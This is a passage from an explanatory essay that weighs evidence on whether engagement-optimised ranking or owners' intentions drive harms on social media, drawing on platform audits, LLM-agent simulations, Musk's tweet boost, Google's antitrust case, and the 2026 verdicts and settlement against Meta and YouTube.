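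The platform soon developed three familiar problems. Users mostly followed members of their own party. The reported separation score of −0.84, on a scale where −1 means no ties between groups, implies that about 92% of ties stayed within a party. The most popular 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. Users with more extreme politics also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so extremity accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

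Larooij and Törnberg write that these problems arose without recommendation algorithms or "engagement optimization". Their basic model doesn't support this, because it selected the strangers' posts by how often other users had reposted them, a simple form of engagement ranking. Of the six changes they tried, putting those posts in chronological order comes closest to removing the engagement objective. The table shows how many followers the most popular user had in each version, averaged over five runs.

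| Version of the platform | Followers of the most popular user | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | Same separation between parties; extreme users more influential |
| Posts with fewer reposts favoured | 132 | No measurable change in separation or in the influence of extreme users |
| Posts from the other party favoured | 188 | Little change |
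| Reasoned and empathetic posts favoured | 168 | Slightly more ties between parties; extreme users less influential; attention slightly less equal overall |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | More following and reposting; little change in separation |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

The chronological version distributed attention much more equally. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same number of followers and 1 means one user has them all, inequality fell from 0.83 to 0.51. In this model, then, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality, but it did not cause the separation between parties or the link between extremity and influence. That link became stronger without engagement ranking. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are unselected.

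The simulation is useful because it changes the ranking for everyone at once and lets the network respond, which the experiments with browser extensions could not do. But its users may not behave like people. A language model given the profile of a committed Republican may act out a stereotype and follow other Republicans more consistently than a real person would. It has probably also learned how people behave online partly from text written on platforms that rank by engagement. If so, removing the ranking from the simulation would not remove the habits that the ranking had encouraged. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but they may share these faults. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point.

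At least one simulation suggests that ranking matters. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes how 13,835 simulated users read real posts from X. Moving news to prominent positions increased their engagement with it more than adding extra news or using celebrities as its source did. The effect of adding news went in the same direction as in a similar experiment on people. The researchers report no such comparison for moving news up the feed, so their main finding about ranking still needs a test with real users.

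### Competition and collective traps

Some people accept that engagement ranking does harm but doubt that any one company could stop using it. If a platform ranked posts differently, users might move to a more engaging rival, and advertisers would follow. New managers with better intentions would face the same choice. In this argument, competition leads companies to choose the objective, so the weak form of the causal claim could still be true. Changing every company's objective at once might reduce the harm even if no company could change alone.

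Alissa Cooper and Zander Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute argue almost the opposite in an essay for ProMarket, where they blame a lack of competition. People stay on a large network because everyone else is there, so its owner can neglect what users want and concentrate on advertisers. Its rivals also depend on advertising and have the same incentives. Cooper and Arnao compare the result to a market full of potato-chip sellers with almost no salad bars.

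Cooper and Arnao acknowledge that TikTok's success is awkward for their argument. A newcomer did break into the market, and YouTube and Instagram responded by copying its feed. That suggests competition spreads engagement ranking, at least when all the competitors sell advertising. Cooper and Arnao reply that the new designs mostly found better ways to hold attention. They expect platforms would serve users better if rivals could enter more easily, but they give no example of a market where this has happened.

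Companies may also have more freedom than the argument about rivals implies. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation slightly and changed the time people spent on each platform by less than half a minute a day, so a manager who refused to consider such a change could not blame competitors alone.

The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues (2023) identified another reason why people might stay on a platform that does them little good. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they asked American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for a few weeks, and how much they would want, or pay, if other students gave it up too. The students' answers could affect real payments, so they had a reason to be honest. On average, they wanted money to give up the platform on their own, but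 would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to give it up.

These answers are consistent. Suppose a student gets $10 worth of fun from an app each month, loses $25 worth of sleep and study to it, and would feel $40 worth of exclusion if she left while her friends stayed. She would want $25 to quit alone, because she would lose the fun and feel excluded but regain the sleep and study. If her friends all left too, she would lose only the fun and regain the sleep and study, so she would pay up to $15 for everyone to leave.

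The finding shows a weakness in using retention as a sign of users' welfare. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people open an app only if it is worth more to them than doing something else. This is still true in a collective trap, but the app has made the alternative worse.

The finding also suggests a harm that a better ranking might not remove. The student could still feel left out when she quit an app with a chronological feed if all her friends used it. The objective may have contributed earlier, since engagement ranking helps a platform attract and keep the users who make it hard to leave. Bursztyn and his colleagues measured how much students valued the platforms' existence, so their study can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the audience's size.

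### A skew with no known cause

Researchers can sometimes measure an unequal outcome precisely without learning what produced it. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is an example. Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, the researchers created 21 TikTok accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On most accounts, they first played up to 400 videos supporting one party, then spent six days playing whatever TikTok recommended. The 323 successful runs produced more than 280,000 recommendations. The researchers used three language models to classify the politics of those with English transcripts, about a quarter of the total.

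Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side than Republican accounts did, and attacks on Democrats made up most of that difference.

The accounts followed the same routine, so differences in their behaviour don't explain the result. The researchers also built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on publicly visible counts, such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The actual skew was considerably larger than these models predicted. The researchers conclude that they can't tell whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

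This doesn't rule out the engagement objective as a cause. According to Cooper and Arnao, TikTok mainly tries to increase time spent and continued use, but outsiders can't see how long people watch each video. If viewers finish attacks on Democrats more often than attacks on Republicans, an algorithm that ranks by viewing time could produce the skew without any political rule. The starting videos could also have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic source accounts belonged to elected officials, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, whose audiences may watch different things.

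A deliberate rule, a larger supply of popular Republican videos or a difference in viewing time would each fit the published figures, so the result doesn't show that anyone at TikTok wanted to help Republicans either. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an earlier audit with 360 bots, found the opposite lean on a platform that also pursues watch time. The two audits used different methods in different years, but together they suggest that an engagement objective doesn't by itself determine which party benefits. TikTok could narrow down the cause of its skew by ranking the same videos with and without its private viewing-time data and comparing the results.

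## Checking what designers' and owners' intentions changed

A deliberate rule might explain TikTok's partisan skew, but outsiders have little evidence of what anyone at TikTok wanted. They know more about X, because its staff have told reporters about orders the owner gave on ranking posts.

The first argument for intentions is that somebody has to choose the objective. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, points out that a platform can easily change the formula that adds up its predictions, as X did when it cut the weight of a reply. Managers can also limit an objective without giving it up. YouTube, for example, kept pursuing watch time but recommended fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. An owner can also override the formula for a particular person or post.

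A defender of the strong form can reply that managers make these choices for profit, so their personal hopes have no separate effect. Zuckerberg's reluctance to accept a fall in MSI is consistent with this. The best test is a decision that profit doesn't easily explain, such as one Elon Musk made in February 2023.

### Musk's own posts

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On the day of the Super Bowl in February 2023, he and President Biden both tweeted support for the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* (2023), which draws on interviews and internal documents, Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand an explanation for the gap. His deputies told the engineers they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. About 80 people worked on it, and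 by Monday afternoon they had exempted Musk's tweets from Twitter's filters and boosted them by a factor of 1,000.

With the weights Twitter used that spring, the heron photograph in the earlier example scored 0.148 and the taunt at cyclists 0.289. If the engineers simply multiplied Musk's scores by 1,000, a dull tweet of his that would normally score 0.001 would score 1 and outrank both. The engineers also exempted him from the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. Some people who didn't follow him opened the app and found a dozen or more of his tweets and replies.

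The engineers may have been correcting a real fault, since some of them estimated that Musk's tweets appeared only about half as often as they should have. But a factor of 1,000 was far more than an error of that size required. After an uproar, Twitter lowered the factor but did not remove it.

The wishes of one person, Musk, clearly changed what millions of people saw. Predicted engagement can't explain the change, because the engineers needed to boost his tweets only where predicted engagement hadn't already put them at the top.

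By chance, Smitha Milli and her colleagues were collecting Twitter feeds for their audit in the same fortnight. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to see which accounts gained from the ranking. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The president's official account appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked ones. This fits Platformer's report, but it doesn't isolate the boost's effect, because Musk's was also the account that most participants followed and the ordinary ranking may have favoured it even without the boost.

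Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying the company also got about 4 extra viewers per 1,000 in the ranked feed. He had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice the number expected by chance, and 28 left-leaning accounts, about half the number expected by chance.

Right-leaning accounts gained from the ranking overall. But once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for Musk's attention, the accounts' verification status and how they posted, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones, while left-leaning accounts still did worse. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets also gained, and right-leaning accounts posted more such tweets. So the owner's behaviour and the engagement objective may both have helped the right, without any rule that favoured conservatives. The study can't establish this, because Musk may have replied to accounts that were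 already spreading fast.

### Paying for reach

Musk also changed who could buy visibility. Before he took over, a blue checkmark meant that Twitter had confirmed an account as authentic and notable, but he let anyone get one by subscribing. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the code Twitter published in 2023 multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The code also had a setting for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts. Neither rule follows from wanting to show people what they will engage with, though selling reach does bring in money.

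Yet Efstratiou and colleagues found that subscribers were no more visible in the ranked feed than accounts with no checkmark. Perhaps Twitter added the multipliers after February, or perhaps subscribers' posts were less engaging and the boost only offset this.

In the 2025 version of the code, the multipliers were gone or no longer ran. X instead gave each author's checkmark status to the model that predicts engagement, and Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how much the status affected its predictions. They suggest that a researcher with access to the model could score matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. Changing the author's name in the same test would show whether X still favours its owner.

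### The lean to the right

Twitter's ranking already favoured the right before Musk bought the company, though his critics often cite X's tilt towards conservatives as evidence of what he wants. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a sample of those on the ranked feed between April and August 2020, to measure how much the ranking increased the reach of tweets by national legislators in seven countries.

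In six of the countries, the ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing one. In Canada, it increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In Britain, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the only country where the difference was not significant. The ranking did not favour far-left or far-right parties over moderate ones.

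Several members of the team worked for Twitter, and conservatives often accused its management of favouring the left. It is therefore unlikely that anyone at Twitter designed the ranking to produce this result, which makes it a good example of an unintended effect.

The cause of the right's advantage is still unclear. When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians one by one, they found no link between a politician's party and how much the ranking helped them. One party can still gain more as a group, because its politicians' audiences may overlap less than the other party's. Suppose two politicians in each party start with separate audiences of 100, and the ranking doubles each audience to 200. If one party's pair end up with the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200. If the other party's pair still have separate audiences, its reach rises to 400. The right's advantage could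 therefore come from how its audiences overlap, from how its politicians write, or from something else.

The second episode involving Musk came in the 2024 election. He endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared activity on prominent political accounts before and after that date. The last column of the table shows the growth in activity on Musk's account divided by the growth on the other accounts.

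| Measure | Musk's account | Other prominent political accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

Musk's lead was largest in views, as you would expect if X had started showing his posts to more people who didn't especially like them. Il Sole 24 Ore reports a similar pattern for Republican accounts, which pulled ahead in views while retweets and likes stayed more balanced. But Musk had just endorsed a candidate, which could also have attracted curious readers and opponents who viewed his posts without clicking "like". Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody outside X can be sure whether the company changed its ranking, and Tech Policy Press calls the findings preliminary.

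In a later article, Graham compares X's algorithm to Robert Moses's low bridges, but the evidence in the two cases is nearly opposite. There is fair evidence that Moses meant to keep buses out, but little that his bridges did so. For X, there is a measured change in July 2024 but no evidence that anybody ordered it.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used automated accounts to audit X during the same election. Accounts with left-leaning interests saw more posts from left-leaning users and fewer from right-leaning ones, and right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. The extra exposure was slightly larger on the left. Ordinary personalisation would produce this pattern, although X could have boosted its owner's posts at the same time.

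Musk's wishes changed the feed in February 2023, but nobody has shown that they caused its political lean. The 2023 experiment in which X's algorithm made some users' opinions more conservative tested the whole algorithm at once, so it doesn't show whether Musk's wishes caused that shift.

### Google after it adopted advertising

Owners can rarely order a change overnight. More often, well-meaning founders need money, and the way they get it changes what they measure. Google is a useful example because its founders described this danger in advance.

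Sergey Brin and Larry Page were doctoral students at Stanford when they presented their search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a company selling phone advertisements could justify showing it. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return an airline's home page when people searched for its name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search.

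In their 1998 paper "The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that the better a search engine was, the fewer advertisements its users would need. They concluded that a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm" was crucial. Two years later Google, by then a company, began selling advertisements.

The US government's antitrust case against Google is the fullest public examination of what followed. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* explains that in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. His evidence included a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue.

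He also found that Google had profitably raised the price of text advertisements well above the competitive level. According to extracts from the opinion in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, the product had also got worse for advertisers, who received less information about which searches had triggered their advertisements and could no longer stop Google from matching those advertisements to loosely related searches.

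Brin and Page expected advertisers to gain at users' expense. They were right that advertising would create a conflict of interest, but advertisers were among the losers. This suggests that a lack of competition caused at least the high prices, since a company that depended on advertisers would have had to treat them better if it had strong rivals.

Search also stayed useful. The same judge called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine and said it had earned the trust of hundreds of millions of daily users. In a survey by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the typical American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. That figure covers all search engines and can't show how much better an independent Google might have been.

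Google's ability to make search results worse without losing money also doesn't show that it has done so. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's rankings for more than 18 years, complained that courts had misread his work. He said that people attempt fewer tasks when search results are worse. If he is right, Google would eventually lose some of the searches it earns money from if its results were poor. Moulton works for Google, but the company could test his claim.

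The founders' good intentions probably don't explain all of this. People who search for a train time, like the viewer with the dripping tap, soon know whether they got what they wanted, so profit alone gives Google some reason to please them. What the founders gave up shows their influence more clearly. They had wanted a transparent, academic search engine, but Google became neither transparent nor academic, although they understood the risk better than almost anyone.

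### A campaign to send people to bed

Unlike Google's founders, who changed how they made money, one of China's largest short-video platforms kept its business model and tried to do some good within it. In the spring of 2022, it ran a campaign against staying up late, for which 28 celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results.

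The platform randomly chose 10% of its users. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised the ranking scores of the reminders until one appeared. An average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one recommendation in 400. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the normal ranking.

During the campaign, the group with the bonus used the app 14.75% more in the small hours and 2.18% more overall. Their late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended. People who never opened the app at night didn't change their behaviour, which suggests the extra use came from the reminders.

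Luo and colleagues think the ranking had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content. The reminders gave these users a chance to show an interest in it, the algorithm learned from their response, and their feeds became more engaging.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Over the next eight weeks, celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% to about 2.04% of recommendations, while games rose from 3.92% to 4.07%. Luo and colleagues argue that games appeal to the same viewers, but these changes are small for such a large effect. Only about 18% of the group with the bonus saw a reminder, compared with about 2% of the other group. If the whole increase came from people who saw one only because of the bonus, one short video nearly doubled their late-night use, which is hard to believe without replication. The platform could test the explanation by showing the reminders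 to some users while preventing the algorithm from learning from their reactions.

Whatever the mechanism, a campaign to reduce late-night use increased it. The platform also wanted to improve its image and study its own ranking, but even a wholly sincere company could have made the same mistake. The platform sent a message discouraging late-night use but kept optimising its ranking for engagement.

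### Putting intentions into the design and the funding

*Value-sensitive design* is a method for building such intentions into the product. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed it since the 1990s, and she described it with Peter Kahn and Alan Borning in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006).

A team using the method on the Chinese app would first list everyone it affects, including people who never open it, such as a viewer's children or colleagues. It would ask which of their values conflict, for example a viewer's need for sleep and their freedom to stay up. It would then find out what those people experience, perhaps by asking viewers the next morning whether they were glad they had kept watching. Finally, it would look for features that support or hinder those values. A video replays automatically if the viewer does nothing, so viewers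 have no natural moment to stop. The team could let people set a time for the feed to end, or lower the scores of videos that viewers tend to regret watching at night.

Either change would alter what the system does, unlike a reminder from a celebrity. But the method depends on managers keeping a feature that reduces viewing, and it gives designers no power to make them keep it. The evidence for the method consists largely of case studies, which seldom measure the effects on society, though they do show that designers can build products this way.

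Wikipedia's contributors also protected their aims by influencing how it was funded. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started the encyclopedia in 2001 with money from Wales's internet company, which sold advertising. In 2002 Sanger mentioned that Wikipedia might carry advertisements one day, and many contributors to the Spanish edition left to start their own encyclopedia. Wales then ruled out advertisements, and in 2003 he created a charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, to run the site. Most of the foundation's money comes from donations.

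Everyone who looks up bicycles on the English Wikipedia gets the same article, whose content volunteers have debated under rules about neutrality and sources. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, gains little if a reader stays for an extra ten minutes. It does have an optimisation objective, since it runs A/B tests on its fundraising appeals, but that objective doesn't determine what the articles contain.

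Comparing Wikipedia with Fandom is more informative than comparing it with Facebook, which people use for different things. Wales co-founded Fandom in 2004 to host fans' encyclopedias of games and television series. It uses the same software as Wikipedia but earns money from advertising. Some of its communities have since left, including the one that writes about the game Minecraft, which moved to another host in 2023 after complaining about intrusive advertisements and other problems. Wikipedia and Fandom shared a founder and a way of writing articles, so their different funding probably explains much of the difference in what readers see around the text.

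A site without an engagement objective can still do harm. A 2021 assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation found that, for about a decade, a group of administrators on the Croatian Wikipedia slanted its articles towards nationalism and played down the crimes of the country's wartime fascist regime. The administrators intended this slant and could block editors who disagreed.

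## Deciding responsibility in court

The administrators who slanted the Croatian Wikipedia intended the result, but most companies sued over a technology's effects did not intend the harm. Courts have long had rules for such cases. Judges and juries consider separately what a company intended, what it knew and what its product did.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the photo feed's engineers add a notification that goes out at 2 a.m., because tests show that it raises daily visits. Teenagers lose sleep, which nobody at the company wanted. A teenager or her state could bring several kinds of claim:

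| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Does the claimant have to prove an intention to harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this was a substantial factor in the harm | No |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not notice, gave no adequate warning, and so contributed to the harm | No |
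| Design defect | The product harmed someone because it was less safe than ordinary users expect, or because the design's risks outweighed its benefits | No, and even a careful company can lose |
| Deception, under New Mexico's consumer law | The company made a misleading statement and knew, or should have known, that it was misleading | No, though the state can collect penalties only for wilful violations |
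| Malice, for punitive damages in California | The company meant to injure someone, or acted despicably with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others" | No, because conscious disregard is enough |

Punitive damages punish a company instead of compensating the victim, so the standard of proof is higher. A claimant must show that negligence is more likely than not, but needs "clear and convincing" evidence of malice. In California, oppression or fraud can also justify punitive damages, and of the three, only fraud always requires intent.

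A claimant does not have to prove what the feed was optimised for, but the objective can be useful evidence. A target for daily visits would help to explain why managers kept the 2 a.m. notification, and an email warning them about lost sleep would show that they knew about the harm. Facebook's internal research on its 2018 ranking change could similarly help a court establish what the company knew.

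### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, whom court papers call K.G.M. The Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial* describes this as the first time a civil jury held a social media platform liable for its design rather than for what users posted. K.G.M. began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), and told the jury that she was on social media "all day long" as a child. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, videos that play automatically and recommendations chosen to hold her attention. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

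K.G.M.'s lawyers also showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg aimed to increase the time people spent on the company's app by more than 10%. He replied that Meta had since moved away from such goals. The emails date from about the time K.G.M. joined Instagram, so they are good evidence of what managers wanted to increase then, but not of how the extra time affected her.

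The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven questions. The first two are whether Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The rest cover whether Meta knew or should have known of a danger to minors, whether it failed to warn them, and whether that failure also contributed to the harm. The jury answered yes to all seven and reached the same conclusions about YouTube. Good Morning America reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question.

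The seven questions for the jury do not mention addiction. The jurors did not have to decide whether Meta wanted to harm children, or whether Instagram had a design defect in the strict sense, although lawyers often discuss the lawsuit as a design-defect case.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, which bring the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube.

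The punitive damages form in K.G.M.'s case had a single question for each company, about "malice, oppression, or fraud", so a yes doesn't show which of the three the jurors found. Their decision was narrower than the account in the Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, a statement from K.G.M.'s lawyers, which says the jurors found "malice, oppression, and fraud" and held the companies liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

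Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Substantial evidence is enough for a reasonable jury to rely on, and a judge can find it without being convinced herself. According to K.G.M.'s lawyers, Kuhl also found substantial evidence that both companies had consciously disregarded the safety of minors. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July, and YouTube appealed too.

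### One person's injury and everyone else's

Meta and YouTube argued that trauma in K.G.M.'s life had caused her problems. Outside the Beltway's *Social Media 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, as saying there was also some evidence that social media had helped her cope. But a substantial factor need not be the only cause, so the jurors could believe both that trauma had hurt her and that the apps had made things worse.

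Researchers also dispute whether social media addiction exists as a medical condition. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder but no social media addiction. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that "clinical addiction" differs from "problematic use". He accepted that problematic use was real and described it as spending too much time on the app. K.G.M.'s side can fairly reply that heavy use can harm someone whether or not psychiatrists have a name for it. That argument is enough for one person's claim, but it doesn't establish how many other users the apps have harmed.

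Suppose an app seriously harms 1 in 100 of the children who use it heavily and makes the other 99 slightly happier. A study of all 100 might find an average effect close to zero, but a jury would still be right to find for the harmed child. Another jury might blame the app for a depression that would have developed anyway. Even many verdicts wouldn't show how common either situation is, because people who sue are not a random sample of users. K.G.M.'s lawsuit was one of three test cases in a group with more than 1,600 plaintiffs.

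The verdict also doesn't isolate the effect of the optimisation objective, because the jurors judged each platform's whole design and operation, including the lack of warnings, against what a reasonable company would have done. They did not have to decide whether K.G.M. would have been better off if Instagram had kept its endless feed and notifications but ranked posts by something else.

### The New Mexico verdict

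A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, in breach of the state's consumer protection laws. The state had accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual predators. Part of its case was an allegation that Instagram's algorithms had recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies accountability*.

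K.G.M. had to prove that Instagram's design or its lack of warnings had injured her. New Mexico could win by showing that what Meta said about safety differed from what it knew or should have known. A company's professed good intentions can therefore add to its liability, if it tells parents that it puts safety first and its own records show otherwise. But a finding of deception is even weaker evidence of what the ranking did to users than a finding of negligence, because a company can mislead people about a risk that its ranking did not create.

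The court set a second phase for May, in which a judge would decide whether Meta had also created a public nuisance.

### What Meta agreed to change

In August 2026, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with nearly all US states. The states had accused it of misleading the public, using features that "induce compulsive use" by minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement is therefore not a finding that Meta's platforms harmed anyone.

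The table combines descriptions of the settlement's main terms from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), and the privacy group EPIC.

| Subject | Rule for users under 18 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | A parent |
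| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | A parent, at least for school hours |
| Like counts | Hidden | A parent |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Banned | Nobody |
| Chronological feed | Available, but not the default | The teenager or a parent |
| Autoplay | On, but users can turn it off | The teenager or a parent |
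| Age checks | Meta must do more to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13 | Nobody |

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

None of these terms changes what the default ranking is tuned to increase. The three summaries include no limit on the behaviours the ranking predicts, their weights or the metrics managers use to approve new features. The chronological feed comes closest. It could greatly reduce the time spent by teenagers who switch to it, as it did for adults in the 2020 experiment, but teenagers who don't switch keep the engagement ranking. Meta also promised to maintain and improve its existing safety measures for teenagers, and these could affect which posts they see.

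The time limit does weaken Meta's incentive to use the ranking to keep its heaviest users scrolling. If a girl would otherwise scroll for four hours, Meta gains no extra time from her after the second hour. But it still gains from a ranking that keeps her brother scrolling for 119 minutes instead of 40. The night block is also much stronger than the bedtime videos on the Chinese platform, because it works however the ranking adapts to the user.

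The settlement also addresses the argument that no company can change alone without hurting its business. Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks for YouTube and TikTok. According to Calvert, they must also pay about $5.3 billion each. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta would clearly benefit from its rivals accepting the same restrictions, and some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation".

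### Design and other people's speech

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that nobody would get addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even with the same endless feed, autoplay and notifications, so these features do harm only through the posts they deliver. That matters because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Goldman calls the line between content and the way a service organises it "illusory". AEI's *Why the Feel Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* says K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided the constitutional protection of free speech by treating the apps as defective goods.

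The paint example shows that the harm requires interesting posts, but the design could still matter. A staircase without a handrail hurts nobody if nobody climbs it, but a handrail still prevents falls when people do. A better test would keep the interesting videos and remove the autoplay. Before the trial, Kuhl wrote that a company could be liable for infinite scroll even if the feature did harm by leading someone to harmful posts. Another expert told Scientific American that Section 230 was mainly meant to spare companies from having to police posts, and a claim against a feature does not require them to do that.

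These replies are convincing for a 2 a.m. notification, which Meta can cancel without favouring one post over another. They are less convincing for ranking, because any change to the weight given to comments moves some posts up and others down, which changes whose speech people see. If a feed harmed a girl by showing her hundreds of videos about extreme dieting, it would be hard to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the videos. Goldman's objection is strongest against claims about the ranking objective, and an appeals court could accept it for ranking while rejecting it for notifications.

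Goldman also worries about people who benefit from social media. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* quotes him as writing that these communities had no voice in the trial. The settlement partly addresses this concern by letting parents lift the time limit, but that doesn't help a teenager who relies on an online group her parents dislike.

### Europe's duty to look for risks

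American courts have mostly dealt with addictive design after someone claimed to have been hurt or misled. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess each year whether their design, including their ranking algorithms, could seriously harm people's physical or mental well-being, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, without finding an injured user or proving that anyone meant harm.

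An early case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. The European Commission opened an investigation in April 2024. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme and promised not to bring it back, and in August the Commission made that promise legally binding. The case was unusually easy because TikTok openly rewarded people for engagement.

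In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendation system. TikTok rejected the findings, and can still reply to them or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

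The proposal to adapt the recommendations goes further than Meta's American settlement because it would affect people who never open their settings. If TikTok changed its ranking only in Europe, researchers could look for equilibrium effects by comparing creators and viewers there with those elsewhere, although Europe differs in many other ways.

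## Applying the test to AI chatbots

A chatbot writes its own answers rather than ranking other people's posts, but its makers still tune it with measurable signals. They have also published what they want it to do. One company changed the signals without changing its published aims, and had to undo the change within days.

### What the companies say they want

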